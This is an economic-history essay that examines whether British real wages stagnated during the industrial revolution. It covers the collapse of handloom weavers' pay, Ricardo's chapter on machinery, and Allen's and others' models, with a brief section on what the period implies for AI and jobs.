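| Allen, 2009 | 56.5% | 55.8% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Allen's social tables, 2019 | 59.1% | 56.6% | 56.6% | 55.1% |
| Crafts | 61.0% | 55.8% | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| Clark | 58.4% | 57.7% | 64.5% | 65.1% |

(The social tables are for 1759, 1798, 1846 and 1867, and the other rows are for 1770, 1800, 1840 and 1860.)

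The large fall in labour's share of income appears only in Allen's 2009 figures. One possible reason is that he added a constant 14 per cent for salaried and self-employed people. According to the social tables, lower-middle-class families rose from 8.6 per cent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846. If many of them lived from better-paid work, average labour income grew faster than manual wages, and a constant percentage would miss this. Robin Matthews and colleagues separately estimated labour's share at 57.8 per cent in 1856, which is also consistent with little change.

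Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that labour's share of income fell from over 80 per cent in the late sixteenth century to less than 60 per cent during early industrialisation, then recovered to about 65 per cent by 1850. Most of the fall happened long before factories existed, but they still see the low point as evidence for a milder version of Engels' pause.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, reach a similar view of the whole period by a different method. They use changes in wages and population since 1250 to estimate the growth of productivity in England, meaning output relative to all the labour, land and capital used. They find that productivity rose by about 2 per cent a decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860. They attribute the stagnation of wages to population growth rather than to owners of capital taking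 the gains. However, they use Clark's wages for unskilled building workers, so their work is not independent evidence about pay. In that series real wages stagnate through the eighteenth century and rise sharply after 1800, which is almost the reverse of Allen's timing.

### Hours, health and early death

Longer working years complicate the figures for output as well as pay. The historian Hans-Joachim Voth used court records of what people were doing at different times of day to estimate that the working year reached as many as 330 days during the industrial revolution. Allen did not correct for this, and acknowledges that some of the growth in output per worker may come from people working more. If the working year lengthened by 16 per cent between the 1780s and the 1840s, as the annual contracts imply, then a 38 per cent rise in output per worker is only about a 19 per cent rise in output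 per day. Humphries and Weisdorf leave open whether people chose to work more, perhaps to buy new consumer goods, or had to because they had more children to feed or less power to refuse the extra work.

Wage figures don't measure workers' health. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy at birth in Britain's large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s, when the national figure was around 40. Many of these deaths were of infants and young children. A family that moved to Manchester for better wages also faced a much higher risk of losing a child.

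Adult height is another measure of living conditions, because children who are often hungry or ill grow less. In 1990, Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory found from military records that average height fell among recruits born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century. This is weaker evidence than the death rates, because recruits were mostly volunteers. When civilian jobs improve, stronger and taller men may stop enlisting, which makes the average recruit shorter even if the population is not. Still, heights and urban death rates both suggest that conditions worsened in the 1830s, just when real wages in most series were beginning to rise.

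### The dispute over AI

The wage figures are now part of an argument about AI policy. In August 2025 the commentator James Pethokoukis, who is generally optimistic about technology, wrote in the Washington Post that Britain's productivity had risen while wages stagnated, and worried that a similar lag might turn people against AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, replied in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) that the stagnation story was "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong".

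ITIF is right that the story is contested, but its evidence barely covers the worst decades, 1790 to 1820, when the consumption wage hardly moved. It cites one study that found large material gains after 1820 and another that found a steady labour share between 1820 and 1870. ITIF also lists war debts, bad harvests and slow productivity growth, which may explain the slow growth in pay but don't disprove it.

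The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) makes a more careful case against using Engels' pause as a guide to AI. It relies on Crafts for the labour share, and adds that the number of Britons in work grew from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, with generally modest unemployment. It attributes the slow growth of living standards to war and to tariffs that kept food expensive. It also says wages grew no more slowly during the pause than in the half-century before, but that depends on the dates. Between 1790 and 1840, the period The Economist uses, the consumption wage in Crafts's table grew by about 0.3 per cent a year, the same as between 1770 and 1800. But much of the growth between 1790 and 1840 came in the 1830s, and from 1800 to 1830 the rate was only half as high.

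In the same month, the MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) drew the opposite lesson. Summarising work by Acemoglu and Johnson, it says that real wages for British workers as a whole were largely flat from the late 1700s into the 1820s, and warns that nothing guarantees workers a share of the gains from AI. Its account of living standards can be true alongside The Economist's account of the labour share, because living standards depend on the consumption wage and the labour share depends on the product wage. The two publications disagree about the cause. Machines could have made living standards stagnate only if they lowered labour's share or changed relative prices, and most estimates show no fall in the share.

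The argument has also reached China, where Caixin's *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* ("Will Engels' pause recur?", 2026) starts from Allen's account. O'Connor thinks both sides are wrong to focus on wages. The data are patchy, she writes, and Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state, so its wages are a poor guide to ours. She quotes the historian E. P. Thompson, who pointed out that some of the bitterest conflicts of the time were about matters that no cost-of-living series covers, such as health, child labour and independence. She is right that we cannot use the figures to forecast the effects of AI, but they can rule out some claims about the past, including that the average British worker was poorer in 1860 than in 1770.

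### What the estimates have in common

In every series, average real pay was higher in 1840 than in 1780. Pay did fall at times. In the Humphries and Weisdorf series, for example, yearly income bought 13 per cent less in the 1790s than in the 1780s. But none of the national estimates shows a lasting fall, and in all of them pay was well above its eighteenth-century level by 1850. Workers in particular trades and places became poorer, as perhaps did many families who lost women's earnings, but the average worker did not become poorer for decades on end.

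Each series also has a long flat stretch, from 1800 to 1830 in Allen's, from the 1780s to the 1810s in the annual contracts, and across much of the eighteenth century in the building wages. These dates affect how much of the stagnation machines could have caused. Steam can have had little to do with a pause that ended by 1800, because Britain had only about 165,000 horsepower of steam engines even in 1830, according to Crafts. Allen's pause, however, coincides with the spread of factories.

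The estimates of income shares all show that capital gained and landowners lost, with rents falling by more than half as a share of income between about 1800 and the 1860s. They differ on whether capital also gained at workers' expense. Labour's share in 1860 is 44.4 per cent in Allen's 2009 figures and 65.1 per cent in Clark's, so for the same national income, workers would have received almost 50 per cent more by Clark's estimate. Most of the other estimates lie between 55 and 62 per cent, which makes a large shift of income away from labour unlikely. The remaining concern is that what workers could buy grew slowly. To emphasise this, Acemoglu and Johnson cite a remark by the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the rise in productivity.

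## What happened to the handloom weavers?

The best-known losers of the period were the handloom weavers, who made cotton cloth at home or in small workshops. In 1806 they earned about twice as much a week as cotton factory workers, but by 1830 they earned well under two-thirds as much as those workers. Machines had first made the weavers prosperous, and their pay had already fallen a long way before power looms became common, so the story often told of a machine destroying a trade is too simple.

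### Cheap yarn and the weaving boom

To make cotton cloth, spinners twist raw cotton into yarn and weavers turn the yarn into cloth. Spinning mechanised first. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century. It took 2,000 hours with the spinning mule that Samuel Crompton introduced around 1780, 1,000 with a larger mule around 1790, and 300 with power-assisted mules around 1795.

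Yarn was now cheap and plentiful, but people still had to weave it by hand. Cotton grew from about 1 per cent of British GDP in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 per cent in 1811–13, and merchants wanted all the weavers they could find. Weaving was easy to learn and took little money to start. An eyewitness account in the Modern History Sourcebook describes people knocking windows through the walls of barns and cart-houses so that they could be used for looms. In the best years, between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

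The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond were wrong about the country as a whole when they wrote in 1919 that the growth of trade soon absorbed anyone the spinning machines displaced, though they may have been roughly right about the cotton districts. High pay for weavers in Lancashire did not help a woman who had spun wool in Suffolk. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* examines the replies of 1,563 parishes to a government survey of poor relief in 1834. In 34 per cent of them women had little or only irregular work, and in 14 per cent they had none. Even by 1851, less than 1 per cent of the population worked in factory jobs that the new spinning machines had directly created, and men and boys held more than half of those jobs.

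### From 240 pence a week to 75

The table combines Acemoglu and Johnson's figures for power looms with the pay and employment figures they take from the statistician George Henry Wood. A shilling was 12 pence (written "d"), and a pound was 20 shillings.

| | Weavers' weekly pay | Factory workers' weekly pay | Handloom weavers | Factory workers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240d | 121d | 184,000 | 90,000 | very few |
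| 1813 | – | about 120d | 212,000 | 107,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 99d | 124d | 240,000 | 126,000 | 14,150 |
| 1830 | 75d | about 120d | about 240,000 | – | – |
| 1833 | – | about 120d | 213,000 | 208,000 | 100,000 |

(Factory workers include spinners as well as weavers.)

These figures are less exact than they look, because merchants paid weavers by the piece. The records show rates for particular cloths, but a weaver's income also depended on how much he or she produced. Weavers seem to have worked longer hours as rates fell, perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day for six days a week by the 1830s. If so, their hourly pay fell further than their weekly pay. One series from near Oldham avoids this problem by giving the pay for a fixed 63 hours of work. That pay fell from 13.75 shillings in 1814 to 9 in 1820 and 5 in 1830.

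Much of the evidence also comes from parliamentary inquiries that weavers had petitioned for, and petitioners had reason to exaggerate. But the Hammonds found similar accounts from people with no sympathy for the weavers. The parliamentary committee of 1835 measured weavers' pay by the average weight of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat that a week's earnings would buy. This average fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25. Weavers clearly suffered immiseration in the strict sense, and no plausible correction to the figures would change that.

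### How much of the fall was due to the power loom?

The spread of the power loom between 1800 and 1820 is unlikely to be the whole reason weavers' pay collapsed, although the MIT Stone Center attributes the collapse to it. By the table's figures, there was one power loom for every 88 handloom weavers in 1813, and according to the historian David Landes, the early machines worked hardly faster than a handloom.

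Pay had already fallen a long way by then. Acemoglu and Johnson calculate that average pay across the cotton industry, counting weavers and factory workers together, was 150 pence in 1815. Factory workers earned about 120 pence and there were about two weavers for each of them, which implies that weavers earned about 165 pence:

(3 × 150 − 120) ÷ 2 = 165

On this rough estimate, more than half of the fall between 1806 and 1820 had happened by 1815.

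One likely cause is that too many people had taken up weaving. The number of weavers almost doubled between 1788 and 1813. Cottontown, a local history site, describes how high wages attracted newcomers to weaving the easier cloths, while the middlemen who supplied the yarn undercut one another and passed the lower prices on to weavers. Spinning machines may have contributed to the oversupply, since many former spinners became weavers. The end of the Napoleonic Wars probably made things worse. Near Colne, in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only about 34 in 1815, a drop much too sudden for a gradual change in technology to explain.

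The power loom mattered more after 1815. By the mid-1820s it could do up to seven and a half times as much work as a handloom, so the 100,000 power looms of 1833 could have matched as many as 750,000 handloom weavers. (Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* equates one power loom with 10 to 20 weavers, which is closer to Landes's estimate for one boy minding two looms.) The power loom probably did not start the collapse, but it removed any chance of recovery. The number of handloom weavers fell to 53,000 by 1847 and 3,000 by 1862.

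None of this required a fault in the machine. Factory owners wanted cloth they could deliver on time. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, explains that a power-loom manufacturer could fill an order promptly, while an employer of cottage weavers could not predict to within two or three weeks when all the cloth would come back. For some owners, that reliability could make up for a somewhat higher cost. The better the loom met owners' needs, the less they needed handloom weavers, and a safer or more obedient loom would not have helped the weavers.

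### Why the weavers stayed

In 1820, when a handloom weaver earned about 20 per cent less than a factory worker, there were more handloom weavers than ever. The simplest reason is that they had few other jobs to move to. Cotton factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving that year. Spinning, the closest related work, was already highly mechanised, and Lancashire had no other booming industry. Returning to farm work was probably difficult too, because landowners had enclosed much of the common land.

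The factories did not particularly want the handloom weavers either. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* explains that mill owners preferred women and children for power looms because they expected them to accept lower wages and be easier to control. A job for a weaver's daughter might help the family, but it did not replace the weaver's own income.

Some weavers also disliked factory work enough to accept lower pay at home. Landes thought they were unwilling to give up their independence. This explanation fits older weavers better than younger ones. W. E. Hickson, who investigated the trade for the government in 1840, believed that younger men were either earning better wages or leaving the trade. He thought the older weavers deserved the most pity, because many had stayed as the trade declined, hoping for better times.

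Handloom weavers went on strike in 1808 and 1818, and petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage. In April 1826, during a severe slump, crowds in east Lancashire spent four days breaking power looms, and aimed to destroy nothing else. By then a weaver there might earn 5 to 8 shillings a week, compared with up to 23 at the start of the century. The Open University account interprets the attacks as a plea for help from a government that had ignored the petitions.

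### Work inside the mill

A weaver who moved to a factory in 1820 might have earned more but would have lost control of the working day. This loss is central to E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). At home, a weaver could decide when to start and stop, and the family worked and ate together. Thompson thought going into the mill meant becoming a servant, or a "hand", and that people resisted until they were too poor to refuse.

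He reprints a Manchester cotton spinner's address to the public, written during a strike in 1818. According to the spinner, people worked from five in the morning until eight or nine at night, with three-quarters of an hour for dinner. They worked behind locked doors in overheated rooms, and anyone a few minutes late lost a quarter of a day's pay. A supervisor judged the fineness of the yarn, which affected a spinner's pay, and his job gave him a reason to side with the owner. Spinners could in theory leave a bad employer, but the larger masters around Manchester had agreed not to hire anyone who had left another master over wages.

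The spinner was making a case for the strikers, and Thompson acknowledges that the account is one-sided. But it shows why comparing weekly wages can mislead. If a weaver earned 100 pence at home and could earn 120 in a mill, the extra 20 pence would have to make up for longer or less flexible hours, constant supervision and the loss of family life. Some people would reasonably refuse, and for those who accepted, the gain would be worth less than 20 pence.

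Thompson thought that work outside the factories was sometimes worse than work inside them. Mill owners needed experienced workers who would stay, and by the 1830s this had led the owners to treat them less harshly. Employers in overcrowded home trades could always find somebody else, so the handloom weavers had very little power over their pay, although they kept some independence over their hours.

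### Who owned the machines

Cotton spinners who complained to Parliament in 1780 distinguished between two kinds of spinning machine. The jenny was small enough for a home or workshop, and poor people often owned one. The "patent machines", such as the water-frame, were used in factories and generally owned by the rich. A family with its own jenny could earn more by spinning more yarn, at least until other people's output brought down the price. The extra yarn from a water-frame belonged to the factory owner.

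Steam made it harder for people with little money to own the best machines. The Manchester spinner recalled "little masters" who ran a few machines with 20 or 30 workers. These masters could not afford steam engines and buildings for 600 or 700 people, and larger firms soon ruined them. Their disappearance also hurt workers, who could no longer leave one little master for another.

A handloom was cheap, but owning one did not stop a weaver from becoming poorer, because its value depended on the price of the cloth it could make. A loom at home was useful in 1795, when yarn was plentiful and weavers were scarce, but much less so in 1830. Weavers would have needed to own part of a power-loom factory to share in the later gains.

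Thompson asked, "By what social alchemy did inventions for saving labour become engines of immiseration?" His answer was that law, ownership and political power determined who gained from an invention and who lost. Ownership explains why the gains from power looms went first to factory owners. It explains less about the earlier fall in weavers' pay, which happened while most cloth still came from handlooms.

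### Ricardo's change of mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, originally thought that machinery benefited everyone. He imagined a machine that let the same number of workers make four times as many stockings, when people wanted only twice as many. Half of the stocking makers would lose their jobs. But the owner of the capital that had employed them would still have it and want to use it, so he would hire them to make something else. Wages would stay the same, and goods would become cheaper.

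The first edition of David Ricardo's *Principles*, published in 1817, contained nothing about machinery harming workers. In May of that year he rejected the economist John Barton's argument that machines could reduce the demand for labour. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labor". Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition and announced there that his opinions had changed considerably. He now wrote that workers' belief that machines often hurt them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

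Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind. He had joined a parliamentary committee on poor relief in 1819, the year troops attacked a large reform meeting in Manchester, and he would have heard a good deal about low wages. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. The chapter doesn't mention handloom weavers, and nobody has found a statement by Ricardo that they were the reason.

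### Ricardo's example

Ricardo explained his new view with a numerical example in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and equipment and £13,000 is in food and other necessities for his workers. He pays them £13,000 a year in wages, which they spend on these goods, and they produce new goods worth £15,000. He puts £13,000 towards next year's wages and keeps £2,000 as profit, a return of 10 per cent on his capital.

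The next year, he has half the workers build a machine while the other half go on producing necessities. The machine and the necessities are each worth £7,500. Wages are still £13,000 that year, so nobody has suffered yet. At the end of the year, he takes his usual £2,000 profit out of the £7,500 of necessities, which leaves only £5,500 for wages.

| | Before | While workers build the machine | Afterwards |
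|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | – | £7,500 | – |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

His capital is still £20,000, made up of £7,000 of old equipment, a £7,500 machine and £5,500 for wages. Each year, the workers he can still afford use the machine to produce £7,500 of goods, enough to replace their wages and give him the same profit as before. He has lost nothing, but the fund for wages has shrunk by 58 per cent.

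Ricardo had earlier assumed, wrongly, that gross income rises whenever net income does. Net income is what goes to capitalists and landlords, here £2,000. Gross income also includes what supports the workers, and it falls from £15,000 to £7,500. The demand for labour depends on gross income, but a capitalist cares about net income.

Ricardo argued that a capitalist might build a machine that leaves profit unchanged because cheaper goods let the same profit buy more, and because the first person to use a machine can make extra money for a time. *Ricardo on Machinery* (Freni and Salvadori, 2016) shows that the example works exactly if the economy is not growing and the machine is useful only on land better than the worst land in cultivation. The capitalist expects an extra profit, but competition for the better land passes it to landlords as higher rent. If the landlords then spend at least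 £8,250 more a year on goods made by labour alone, total employment does not fall. The rent increase would have to be very large, since the whole business originally produced only £15,000 a year.

Ricardo's example does not describe the cotton industry well, because in it workers suffer from a fall in output by half. Britain's imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million pounds a year in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s, so the output of cotton goods must have grown enormously. The weavers suffered because factories could make this growing quantity of cloth without them, which is closer to the displacement effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

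### Did Ricardo expect the harm to last?

Readers have disagreed about whether Ricardo's chapter supports workers' opposition to machines since it appeared. Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, notes that Thomas Malthus and J. R. McCulloch thought it did, while John Stuart Mill and the twentieth-century economist John Hicks thought it answered that opposition.

Both readings have some basis in the text. Ricardo wrote that the harm was often serious, and that demand for labour would rise with capital, but more slowly. But he also expected cheaper goods to let capitalists save more, and these savings to "soon" create a larger fund than the one workers had lost. He said he had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, whereas real inventions came gradually and mostly used new savings rather than money already spent on wages. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital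 would then go abroad and employ nobody in Britain.

These passages suggest that he expected the harm to workers as a class to be temporary. He did not say how long it would last, or claim that the people who recovered would be the same ones who had lost their work. Someone who began weaving at 20 in 1806 was 44 in 1830, when weekly pay was less than a third of what it had been.

### Weavers compared with other workers

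The weavers were a large group but not typical of British workers. Britain already had about 4.5 million people in work in 1760, so even at their peak of 240,000, cotton handloom weavers were probably fewer than one worker in twenty. If one worker in twenty starts on average pay and then loses 60 per cent of it, the national average falls by only 3 per cent. Rising pay in other jobs could easily hide a fall of that size, which could not by itself hold average pay down for a generation.

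Wages in other trades did not collapse as the weavers' did. According to figures from Gregory Clark that Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce, skilled builders' money wages rose by about 17 per cent between the 1800s and the 1820s, and farm workers' by about 16 per cent. Consumer prices rose by perhaps 10 per cent over roughly the same period, so these workers were slightly better off at most. In several regions, coal miners' money pay was much the same in 1822 as in 1800. Acemoglu and Johnson reasonably conclude that other industries did little to make up for the losses in weaving, but this does not show that power looms kept builders' or miners' pay down. The country had only 14,150 power looms in 1820, and wars, harvests and rapid population growth affected every trade.

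## Why did pay lag behind output?

The handloom weavers were too few to hold down average pay across the country, so the lag needs a broader cause. Allen proposed that Engels' pause occurred because technology raised what workers could do faster than owners could build the houses, workshops and machines they needed. In his account, capital became scarce and earned more, and pay stood still until investment caught up.

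### Allen's model

In Allen's model, output depends on land, capital and effective labour, *AL*, where *L* is the number of workers and *A* is how much each one can do. Technical change is labour-augmenting, meaning that it raises *A*, and a 10 per cent rise in *A* has the same effect on output as 10 per cent more workers. Each input earns what one more unit of it adds to output.

Each year the capital stock grows by the amount invested, less the 2.4 per cent of existing stock lost to wear. Allen assumed that only landlords and capitalists saved, because surviving household budgets show that workers, on average, did not. He estimated that capitalists saved 19.6 per cent of their profits and landlords 13.8 per cent of their rents. Investment therefore rises when profits take a larger share of national income.

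By Allen's estimates, *A*, the measure of how much technology increases each worker's effective labour, grew by 0.4 per cent a year before 1801 and by 1.3 per cent a year over the next three decades. The effective workforce therefore grew faster than the capital stock. Because capital and labour could not easily replace each other, the scarcity of capital raised its share of income, and wages stagnated. Capital owners then saved out of their larger incomes, and investment rose from about 6 per cent of national income in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s and 1840s. Once there was enough capital, wages rose along with output.

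Allen argued that technical progress shifted income from workers to capitalists, as Marx expected, but that the capitalists invested part of the gain. He found it somewhat ironic that this investment ended the wage stagnation at about the time the *Communist Manifesto* appeared.

### The arithmetic of scarce capital

A simpler formula than Allen's shows how this works. It leaves out land and keeps the elasticity of substitution, σ, constant:

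capital's income ÷ labour's income = *c* × (*K* ÷ *AL*)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

Here *K* is the capital stock and *c* is a constant. If σ is one, the exponent is zero and the division of income never changes. If σ is 0.2, close to Allen's estimate for Britain in 1810, the exponent is −4. A 10 per cent fall in *K* ÷ *AL* then raises capital's income relative to labour's by about 52 per cent (0.9^−4 ≈ 1.52).

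Suppose that labour initially receives 70 per cent of income and capital 30 per cent, and that each worker then becomes 11.1 per cent more effective. The effect on pay depends on how much owners add to their capital.

| Capital per worker | Output per worker | Average pay | Labour's share | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | +7.1% | −7.4% | 60.5% | +41% |
| +4.2% | +8.8% | 0 | 64.3% | +24% |
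| +11.1% | +11.1% | +11.1% | 70% | 0 |

In the first row, pay falls even though each worker can do more. A haulage firm with ten lorries gains little if its ten drivers can now do the work of eleven, and it would pay less than before to keep the tenth driver. The second row resembles Engels' pause, because output rises and pay does not change. In the third row, capital has grown as fast as the effective workforce, and workers get the full benefit of being able to do more.

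In Allen's model, workers suffer from having too little capital to work with, and more investment always raises their pay. It also raises labour's share of income if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is low, but would reduce that share if σ were above one. No worker in this model loses a job to a machine, whereas in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model machines take over work, so more of them can mean less for people to do.

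Allen gives two reasons to think the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was low. Much investment went into housing and other urban infrastructure, and each new town job needed a certain amount of both, whatever the wage. Most industries also had little choice of production method. In the 1760s, weavers used similar looms in England, where wages were high, and in India, where they were low. Power looms widened the choice in weaving, but only a few industries had changed that much.

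### How Allen fitted the model

Allen used a more flexible formula, the translog production function, which includes land and lets the elasticities differ between pairs of inputs and change over time. He fitted it to the division of income at two dates, setting the shares of labour, capital and land at 68, 10 and 22 per cent for 1770 and at 58, 32 and 10 per cent for 1860. He then adjusted the growth of *A*, period by period, until the model's output matched historical output, and repeated both steps until the numbers stopped changing. The elasticity of 0.2 is a result of this procedure and was not measured separately, though some studies of modern economies have found values as low.

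The labour shares he entered are more than ten points higher than those in his own historical series, but they fall by a similar amount, 10 points compared with 12 in the series. He described the values he chose as typical of those years.

Allen made the model match output throughout, and income shares in 1770 and 1860, so it can be tested only on the path of wages, profits and rents between those two dates, and on everything after 1860. The model reproduces the flat wages of the early nineteenth century, their later rise, and the doubling of the profit rate between 1800 and 1840. Its errors are larger after 1860, which Allen attributes to cheap imported grain, foreign investment and emigration, none of which the model includes.

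These tests are weaker than they look. With a low elasticity, a pause in wage growth follows almost automatically once *A* speeds up and capital does not. Allen also took the date of the speed-up from the output figures. When he refitted the model to Gregory Clark's more optimistic wage series, it worked almost as well, so the model's fit cannot help us choose between the two series.

Allen's growth figures also show how far capital caught up. The table gives annual rates, with capital per worker calculated from his estimates of how much it contributed to output.

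| | Effectiveness of each worker | Capital per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1830 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 1.6% |

(The first column's periods differ slightly, and its last rate is for the years to 1896.)

The gap narrowed sharply after 1830, as the model requires, but it never closed. It widened a little after 1860, when wages grew fastest. Capital does not have to keep pace exactly in Allen's full formula, because land is a third input and its share was shrinking. Still, the catch-up in capital explains the end of the pause better than it explains why wages then grew faster than output.

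The assumption that progress was labour-augmenting is also questionable. Otojanov, Fouquet and Granville (2022), in *Factor prices and induced technical change in the industrial revolution*, found that British industry saved labour through steady investment and technical change that made capital and energy more effective. Making capital more effective is like adding more of it, so if each machine improved as fast as each worker, the simple formula would need a ratio that did not fall in place of *K* ÷ *AL*, and capital would not have become scarce.

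### Population growth

Allen used the model to estimate what would have happened without each of the period's two big changes. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, incomes did not grow and inequality did not change. When he kept the historical rise in productivity but stopped population growth, the pause disappeared and wages rose almost as fast as output. The division of income hardly changed, because owners no longer had to house and equip a growing number of workers.

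Population growth was therefore necessary for the pause in real wage growth, but not enough to cause it alone. Britain's population grew as fast after 1860 as in the first half of the century, yet real wages rose.

Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, give population a larger role. They used English records of births, deaths and pay from 1570 to 1850 to estimate a simple relationship:

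growth of real pay = *c* − *β* × population growth

Here *c* is how fast pay would grow with a constant population, and *β* is how strongly population growth pulls that rate down. For 1761 to 1850 they estimated *c* at 1.65 per cent a year and *β* at about 1.1, so real pay could hold steady with population growing by up to 1.5 per cent a year. Before 1760 the limit was only 0.4 per cent. Population growth peaked at about 1.5 per cent a year at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, which on these estimates was about the most the economy could absorb without real pay falling.

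Two changes caused the surge in population. The birth rate rose by almost 6 per 1,000 people between 1770 and 1815, apart from any effect of pay, mainly because more people married and married younger. The death rate fell by a similar amount between 1780 and 1830 as epidemic diseases, especially smallpox, came under control. In a simulation without these changes, real earnings grew by 1.15 per cent a year between 1780 and 1840, about a percentage point faster than they actually did.

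The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is very uncertain. The standard error of *β* is 2.3, twice the estimate, so the true value could be zero. The estimate fell to 0.16 when Crafts and Mills used Allen's series for London builders instead, and rose to 3.0 when they started the later period in 1770 instead of 1761. At 0.16, slowing population growth by one percentage point would have added less than a fifth of a point to pay growth.

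Bouscasse and colleagues also blame population growth, but in their model it lowers wages because the amount of land is fixed. As more people share that land, each additional worker produces less. They estimate that before 1760, a workforce 10 per cent larger lowered real wages by about 6.5 per cent once capital had adjusted. By 1860 the effect had fallen to about 4 per cent, because coal had replaced energy sources that took up land, such as firewood and fodder for draught animals. England and Wales got about 12 times as much energy from coal in 1850 as in 1750.

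On those figures, population growth one percentage point slower would have raised pay growth by roughly half a point a year, leaving pay about a third higher after 60 years. That is less than Crafts and Mills found but more than the whole rise in Feinstein's real wage between 1780 and 1840. However, the model's formula, read literally, gives workers only 23 per cent of income before 1760, far less than any direct estimate. Bouscasse and colleagues point out that land's share would be lower than their formula implies if land and labour could not easily be substituted for each other.

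Regional figures suggest that population growth alone did not determine wages. Crafts and Mills report that between 1770 and 1840 Lancashire's population rose by about 370 per cent, while farm workers' real wages there rose by 23 per cent. Rural Dorset's population grew by only 80 per cent, yet farm workers' real wages there fell by a quarter. Lancashire's industry created enough demand for labour to absorb far more people than Dorset's farms could. The real-wage figures are rough estimates because there is no separate cost-of-living index for each county.

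Industrialisation may also have caused some of the population growth. The historian Jack Goldstone argued that better job prospects for wage workers encouraged earlier marriage. The economist George Boyer instead attributed much of the rise in births between 1780 and 1820 to child allowances paid under the Poor Law, the system of parish relief. If Goldstone is right, industrialisation itself slowed the growth of pay by adding to population growth. Crafts and Mills think the evidence leans against him but consider the question unsettled.

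### War and the price of food

An older explanation is bad luck and bad policy. In 1976 Joel Mokyr and Eugene Savin argued that poor harvests and the Napoleonic Wars raised food prices and so held back real wages. Jeffrey Williamson later added the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports and kept food expensive until 1846. Allen replied that his model explains the main trends without any of these factors, and wondered whether they were incidental.

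That reply is not convincing when applied to living standards. Allen's model fits without food prices, but that does not show that food prices had no effect. The model has only one good, so bread cannot become expensive relative to cloth. In 1800, when grain prices spiked, real earnings were 28 per cent below the level that Crafts and Mills's population model predicts.

In Crafts's figures, output per worker rose by 9.6 per cent between 1800 and 1830 and labour's share of income rose slightly, so the product wage grew by 19 per cent. But the prices workers paid rose by about 14 per cent relative to the prices of what Britain produced, so the consumption wage grew by less than 5 per cent (1.19 ÷ 1.14 is about 1.05). On these figures, the whole lag in living standards after 1800 came from relative prices.

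It is harder to say how much of the gap was due to war or the Corn Laws. Either more expensive food or cheaper exports, such as cotton cloth, would produce the same gap, and both occurred at various times. The Corn Laws did not stop wages from rising altogether, since the consumption wage rose by 11 per cent in the 1830s, while they were still in force. Food prices explain the worst years well and probably slowed wage growth over the whole period, but nobody has cleanly separated their effect from that of falling export prices.

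### Surplus labour

The economist Arthur Lewis described another way for wages to stagnate while output grows. In his 1954 model of developing countries, farms support more workers than they need. Employers in modern industry can hire these extra workers at a wage near subsistence, so industry's expansion raises profits but not pay. Owners reinvest the profits, and wages start to rise only after industry has absorbed the surplus workers.

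This fits the two phases of British pay well, but Allen thinks it fits Britain badly in other respects. Only 36 per cent of British workers were in agriculture in 1801, compared with 75 to 80 per cent in the countries Lewis had in mind. The Poor Law effectively paid men to stay in the countryside, which slowed migration to the towns. British wages were stagnant, but they were well above subsistence and among the highest in Europe and Asia.

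Allen is probably right about farming, but Lewis's idea may still describe part of the economy. Handloom weaving was an overcrowded trade that workers could not easily leave, and factories could expand for decades without raising pay much above 120 pence a week. Allen kept the other half of Lewis's model, in which rising profits fund the investment that eventually raises wages.

### Slow productivity growth

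Crafts has a simpler explanation, that there was little growth for workers to share. Growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour, capital and land used, limits how much the rewards of all three can rise together in the long run. Crafts puts this growth at 0.32 per cent a year from 1770 to 1800, 0.38 per cent from 1800 to 1830, and 0.64 per cent from 1830 to 1860. Allen's estimates for the last two periods are much higher, at 0.69 and 0.94 per cent.

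The famous inventions affected only part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed 13.4 per cent of workers, while most of farming and services had changed little. Early steam engines burned so much coal that they were often not worth using. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, 0.2 between 1830 and 1850, and 0.4 over the next 20 years.

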